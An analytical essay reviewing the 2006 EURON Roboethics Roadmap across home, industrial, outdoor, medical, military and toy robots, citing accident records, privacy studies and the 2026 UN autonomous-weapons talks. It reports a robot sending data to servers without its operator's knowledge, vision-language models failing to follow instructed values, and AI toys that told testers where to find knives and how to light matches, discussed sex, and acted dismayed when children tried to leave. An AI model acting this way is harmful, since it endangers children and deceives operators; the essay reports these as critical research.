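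The Roadmap proposes encrypting the robot's data, which would protect Rose if someone stole the robot or intercepted the data. But if the manufacturer holds the key, the company most likely to be liable controls the evidence, and if Rose holds it, she may be unconscious when investigators need it. Splitting the key between Rose's family and an independent investigator would be better than either.

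Encryption also does not protect data from its authorised recipient. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that a G1 was sending reports to remote servers every five minutes over an encrypted connection without notifying its operator. The reports covered the robot's battery, joints, orientation and running software services. The researchers could not confirm that it sent sound or pictures. They argue that the practice breaks the EU's data protection rules on lawful processing and informing people. Mayoral-Vilches runs a robot security company and has an interest in alarming findings, but even on the narrowest reading, data left the robot without its operator's knowledge.

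Some information can leak even if nobody reads the data. *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments* (2024) shows that the sizes of a vacuum cleaner's data packets were enough to identify its scheduled runs and the moments when someone used its app. The method failed when a person started the cleaning by hand. Similar patterns might reveal when Rose is usually out.

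Collecting less data is a more thorough remedy. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends that a care robot process its data locally, keep filtered events such as "suspected falls" instead of raw video, delete the underlying data on a schedule and have a one-touch pause. This is good advice for everyday use, but it would have ruined the investigation of Rose's accident. The robot never detected her fall, so a log of suspected falls would have been empty, and the investigators needed the raw camera data to discover that the camera was faulty. A pause button could also leave a gap in the record if Rose forgot to switch the robot back on.

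The remaining choice is how much raw data to keep and for how long. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard that leaves most of this to the manufacturer. The draft suggests saving a camera image about every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, but images and sound are optional. Recording the robot's decisions and the reasons for them is also optional, so a recorder could comply and still be useless to an investigator. New records overwrite the oldest when the memory is full, so the retention period depends on memory size and will grow as memory gets cheaper. The draft requires a checksum to detect corrupted records, but it doesn't require encryption or set rules for who may read the records.

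A fixed limit of about a day on stored data, together with the split key, would preserve most of what Rose's investigators used while storing much less of her life. Aircraft recorders keep 17 to 25 hours. Work on the robot recorder has continued, and in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers investigate a staged accident using the recorder's data and witness interviews. Retention for home robots remains unsettled, and *Beyond Tasks* (2026) still treats what they should collect, and for how long, as a research question.

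Evidence so far suggests that a robot told to put Rose's privacy first may not reliably do so. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, which interpret images and text and can plan a robot's actions, on 8,707 artificial household scenes. Each scene had several reasonable actions that favoured different values. Left to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and they chose privacy less often. When told to follow a value that conflicted with its usual choice, a model picked a correct action only 13.4% to 24.6% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing.

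Those figures cover all the values together, not just privacy, and most of the models were small. Training can also help. After Han and colleagues trained one of the models on their scenes, its success rate in the conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%.

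## Industrial, outdoor, medical, military and educational robots

### Industrial robots

Factory robots were the best-established robots in 2006. The Roadmap calls them "the main field of research, application and manufacturing" but gives them less than a page. The section covers robotic arms, workcells and whole assembly lines, which weld, paint, assemble, pack and inspect products. The benefits it lists are higher productivity, better quality, very small devices, and machines taking over "dangerous, heavy, de-humanising jobs". There is some evidence for the last benefit. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) cites German research in which exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%.

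The Roadmap lists only two problems, lost jobs and "technical dependability", and does not mention injuries. Both of its recommendations are about jobs: welfare policies to help workers change occupation, and education programmes to teach new skills.

By the time the workshop met in Genoa, robots had killed at least 21 workers in the United States alone. The first was Robert Williams, 25, at a Ford plant in 1979. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the robot was supposed to fetch parts from storage but was too slow, so Williams was getting a part himself when its arm hit him in the head. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, adds that the robot kept working and that nobody found him for half an hour.

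Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, confirmed 41 further deaths between 1992 and 2017, 19 of them before 2005. Winfield and colleagues cite 61 for a slightly shorter period. Layne's count is probably lower because Layne read each record and discarded those in which the word "robot" only described part of the person's job.

NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes one such accident, in 1984. A 34-year-old die-cast operator with 15 years' experience entered the working area of a running robot, probably to clear scrap metal off the floor. The safety rail around the area had gaps of 32 and 19 inches. The robot pinned him against a steel post and kept pressing on his chest. A colleague came to look only because an air hose had been hissing for 10 to 15 minutes, and the workers who tried to free him could not get the robot's controller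 to work. He died five days later. NIOSH warned that such posts, which are meant to stop a robot's arm if it goes out of control, can trap a person.

More dependable robots would probably not have saved either man. Neither account mentions a malfunction, and the robot in 1984 seems to have been following its 27-step program. Of Layne's 41 cases, 32 involved a robot moving under its own power when it hit or caught someone, and 24 happened during maintenance. A robot that repeats its movements perfectly is still dangerous to anyone in its way. The list needed to include worker safety and liability.

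The two deaths also count against Veruggio's remark that robotics had not yet met "practical ethical cases". After Williams died, his family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered its manufacturer to pay them $10 million. In the 1984 case, NIOSH thought the major factor may have been the operator's behaviour, because he had finished a training course three weeks earlier and colleagues had warned him. His employer then put up a fence that closed the gaps. How far a company may rely on warnings when it could build a fence is a practical ethical question.

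Deaths are only a small part of the harm. Suresh and colleagues found 1,076 robot-related injury claims in Ohio from 2001 to 2020, most of them minor. South Korea had 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. Encouragingly, annual claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the period while robots became more common worldwide. But about three quarters of the Ohio claims involved robotic arms that share a workspace with people, where a fence can't separate the two.

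### Outdoor robots

The Roadmap divides outdoor robots into land, sea, air and space robots. Land robots include driverless mining trucks, cranes, tractors, road vehicles, and machines for rescue, mine clearance and cleaning up pollution. Sea robots do research, inspect oil and gas facilities and help submarines in distress. Air robots monitor weather and traffic, and space robots explore planets and run laboratories.

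A robot can go into a mine after blasting to stabilise the roof, or search a collapsed building for survivors. The EURON Roboethics Roadmap also predicts that outdoor robots will grow food for a larger population, expand knowledge of the earth and space, and help people exploit natural resources more efficiently.

Exploitation also appears in the first of the four problems, "excessive anthropization and exploitation of the planet". (Anthropization is the transformation of natural environments by people.) The Roadmap does not say at what point efficient exploitation becomes excessive, and greater efficiency can either reduce environmental harm or increase it. A robot that sprays individual weeds may reduce pesticide use, while one that repairs equipment in very deep water may make it profitable to drill there. The second problem is the threat to other forms of life. Unlike most entries in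 the taxonomy, these two directly apply the Roadmap's principle of responsibility towards the biosphere.

The third problem, technology addiction, is hard to apply to mining trucks and space probes. The term may refer to farms and ports coming to depend on machines.

The last problem is dual use, the concern that people would convert civilian robots into military devices or use them for terrorism or pollution. This was a good forecast. In Ukraine, both armies have since fitted commercial drones with explosives, and Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, lists Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and several African civil wars among the other places where drones are now used as weapons. Neither of the Roadmap's recommendations deals with dual use. The Roadmap recommends that environmental organisations promote research on how robots affect nature and that scientists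 monitor the impact of their technologies, but it recommends nothing for the companies that make the machines or mine with them.

The list also omits the safety of people around these robots, although the robots include self-driving vehicles on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but decided not to charge Uber. The list leaves out liability too, although it has probably mattered more to the public here than in any other area. By contrast, *The Quest for Roboethics*, a later survey of the field, has a separate part on the ethics of robot cars.

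### Health care

Medical robotics includes surgical robots, "bio-robotics" such as artificial limbs, organs and senses, assistive robots for patients and for elderly or disabled people, and tiny robots for biological research. According to the Roadmap, the US Food and Drug Administration approved "the first completely robotic surgery device" in July 2000. The phrase is misleading because a surgeon at a console controls the instruments of the device, the da Vinci system.

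The EURON Roboethics Roadmap lists several expected benefits of medical robots: greater precision, better performance of complex therapies, faster recovery from surgery through small incisions, a better life after disease or accident, and more independence for people who need care. It also lists problems, including the machines' size, cost, functionality and dependability, and breakdowns that could kill a patient. Another listed problem is "reduced dexterity, workspace, and sensory input to the surgeon", although one of the listed benefits is that robots "can restore surgeon's dexterity".

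The two entries on dexterity are compatible. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon works with long instruments through small cuts, which limits hand movement and dulls the sense of touch. A robot can restore much of the movement without restoring the sense of touch. But most of the lost dexterity comes from keyhole surgery itself, so it is odd to count it against the robots.

A more serious fault is that the list does not mention privacy, consent or dignity. All three are among the Roadmap's own principles, which come from bioethics and so suit this subject.

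Consent is more complicated with a surgical robot than with ordinary surgery. Besides the risks of the operation, a patient may want to know how often the surgeon has used the machine and what the team will do if it stops partway through. With an assistive robot, a relative or a care home may choose the machine for someone who cannot consent. Privacy also matters, because a robot that helps someone wash or take medicine collects information that the person might not tell even their family. The Roadmap lists privacy as a problem for intelligent homes but apparently not for hospital robots, even though the same robot could be used in both places.

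Dignity is harder to turn into a rule because some people would rather have a machine lift them out of bed than have a stranger do it, while others would feel treated like an object. A designer cannot know each patient's preference in advance, but a hospital can ask and keep a human alternative available. The list also leaves out the ethical side of cost, which is that an expensive robot may help only those who can pay.

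The EURON Roboethics Roadmap recommends "high security and reliability" and a joint committee with "bioethics people". Perhaps the committee was meant to deal with consent and dignity. If so, the Roadmap would have been clearer had it stated the committee's purpose.

### Military robots

The military area has three parts. "Intelligent weapons" are existing weapons with more automation, such as autonomous tanks, guided bombs, unmanned aircraft and submarines, and systems that control other weapons. "Robot soldiers" are humanoids that would replace people one for one in urban combat, patrols, surveillance and indoor security, without any change to the surroundings or the rules of engagement. "Superhumans" are human soldiers with exoskeletons, artificial sensors or augmented reality.

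The EURON Roboethics Roadmap first lists four benefits of military robots: superior strength, fewer deaths "in the Robotized Army", better performance by augmented soldiers, and "unemotional behaviour, potentially more ethical than humans". It then lists the problems.

- Robots may be unable to manage "the unstructured complexity of a hostile scenario".
- Robots that learn may behave unpredictably, for the reasons given in the chapter on humanoids.
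- It may be unclear who is liable for a robot's errors or crimes.
- People who serve alongside robots may suffer psychologically.
- People may have trouble telling humans from robots.
- Augmented soldiers may suffer stress and dehumanisation.

The list of problems omits a concern raised in the introduction, that armies could use robots against populations that have none. The omission matters more because the only saved lives listed among the benefits are those of the army with the robots. A government that can fight without losing its own soldiers may go to war more readily, and the people on the other side would suffer the consequences.

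### Could a robot soldier be more ethical?

The first three problems weaken the claim about ethical behaviour. A robot without emotions can still mistake a farmer with a spade for a man with a rifle. Lack of emotion helps only if the robot has understood the situation, and the EURON Roboethics Roadmap itself expresses doubt that a robot could do so in a hostile and disorderly place.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for ethical robot soldiers in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Human soldiers, he argues, may be frightened, exhausted or angry about the deaths of friends. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about a tenth reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. A robot would not act out of fear or revenge. It also has no need to defend itself, so it can hold its fire until it is certain of the target.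 Arkin adds that robots may eventually have better sensors than people and could report crimes by the soldiers around them. He accepts that robots would not be faultless, but thinks they might break the laws of war less often than people do.

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, disputes this in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012). The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish civilians from fighters. Sharkey argues that robots cannot do this reliably, particularly where fighters wear no uniform, and that no legal definition of a civilian is precise enough to program. Soldiers must also judge whether the expected civilian deaths from an attack would be excessive compared with its military value. He thinks this takes human judgement, and points out that nobody can hold a robot accountable for getting it wrong.

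Machine vision has improved greatly since 2012, which weakens Sharkey's point about recognising people. It does much less to answer his point about proportionate force, because better vision does not settle how many civilian deaths are acceptable in destroying a bridge. Arkin's argument works best for narrow tasks with few civilians nearby, such as defending a ship against missiles. The Roadmap describes robot soldiers fighting in cities, where Sharkey's objections are strongest.

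Emotion also restrains soldiers. Some spare an enemy out of pity or refuse an order to shoot civilians because it horrifies them. An army of robots would not commit atrocities out of anger, but it would probably carry out an atrocity that its commander ordered, unless its designers had managed to build in a refusal. Designing robots to refuse such orders is part of machine ethics, which Veruggio had postponed.

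The Roadmap's recommendations are mild. They call for public debate on the problems "facing democracies", critical thinking among roboticists who do military research, and working groups on compliance with international regulations. None of them would require a person to approve the use of force.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Twenty years later, there is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

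The members met in Geneva for a week in November 2026. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

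The talks ended in a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems about right. Some observers and former officers now suggest negotiating outside the convention, where no single country would have a veto, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay away from those talks.

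It is unclear how far autonomous weapons have spread since 2006. Deen describes a growing deployment of them, "particularly drones", but humans steer many military drones. Activists quoted by ABC News say that armies have in a few cases used drones that can strike targets independently, but that widespread use has not yet begun.

### Education and entertainment

The last area, which the Roadmap calls "edutainment", covers robot kits for schools, toys, entertainment, art and sexual robots. Its main example of a toy is Aibo, Sony's robot dog, which cost about $2,000 and had sold more than 150,000 units since 1999. Entertainment includes advertising, theatrical effects and reconstructions of vanished environments that visitors could walk through. In art, robots serve as tools, actors and parts of installations that respond to viewers.

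The EURON Roboethics Roadmap makes its most confident claims about robot kits. It argues that students learn faster from real objects than from formulas, and that building a robot teaches mechanics, electronics, programming and teamwork together. It recommends that schools teach robotics and monitor its effects on learning. The Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics), which coordinated the project, had an interest in giving this advice, though the advice may still be good.

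The problems are mostly psychological. Toys might make children lose touch with the real world, confuse the natural with the artificial and the real with the imaginary, or become addicted to technology. Sexual robots might cause problems of intimacy and attachment. The roadmap also lists safety and reliability, misinformation, and technology that "can prevail over creativity".

The Roadmap lists among the benefits that sexual robots "could decrease the sexual exploitation of women and children". It gives no evidence for this, and the same section predicts that people will use such robots for purposes "from therapy to prostitution". The argument for the claim is that some customers would choose a robot over a person, which would shrink the sex trade. The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, who launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015, replies that earlier substitutes such as pornography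 have not reduced prostitution, and that the robots would encourage buyers to treat people as things. Neither side can cite a measured effect of the robots themselves. The claim is harder to defend for children because it seems to assume childlike robots, which might encourage abuse instead of replacing it.

The EURON Roboethics Roadmap suggests that a robot toy could be a "friend" or "brother" to an only child and could help autistic children. But the more convincing a toy is as a brother, the more likely it is to confuse a child about what is real. The robot dog Aibo could whimper and dance, whereas a toy with a language model can hold a conversation, which increases both the benefit and the risk of confusion.

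The Roadmap recommended that psychologists monitor the effects of robot toys on children and that consumer organisations monitor the toys' safety. In November 2025 a US consumer group, the PIRG Education Fund, published tests of a handful of AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Some of the toys acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to leave. Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy that used an OpenAI model, told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sex in detail. The sample was too small to show how common such failures are, and because the testers were adults, the report does not show how children react to the toys. FoloToy withdrew the bear after the report came out and resumed sales within weeks, saying it had improved the safeguards.
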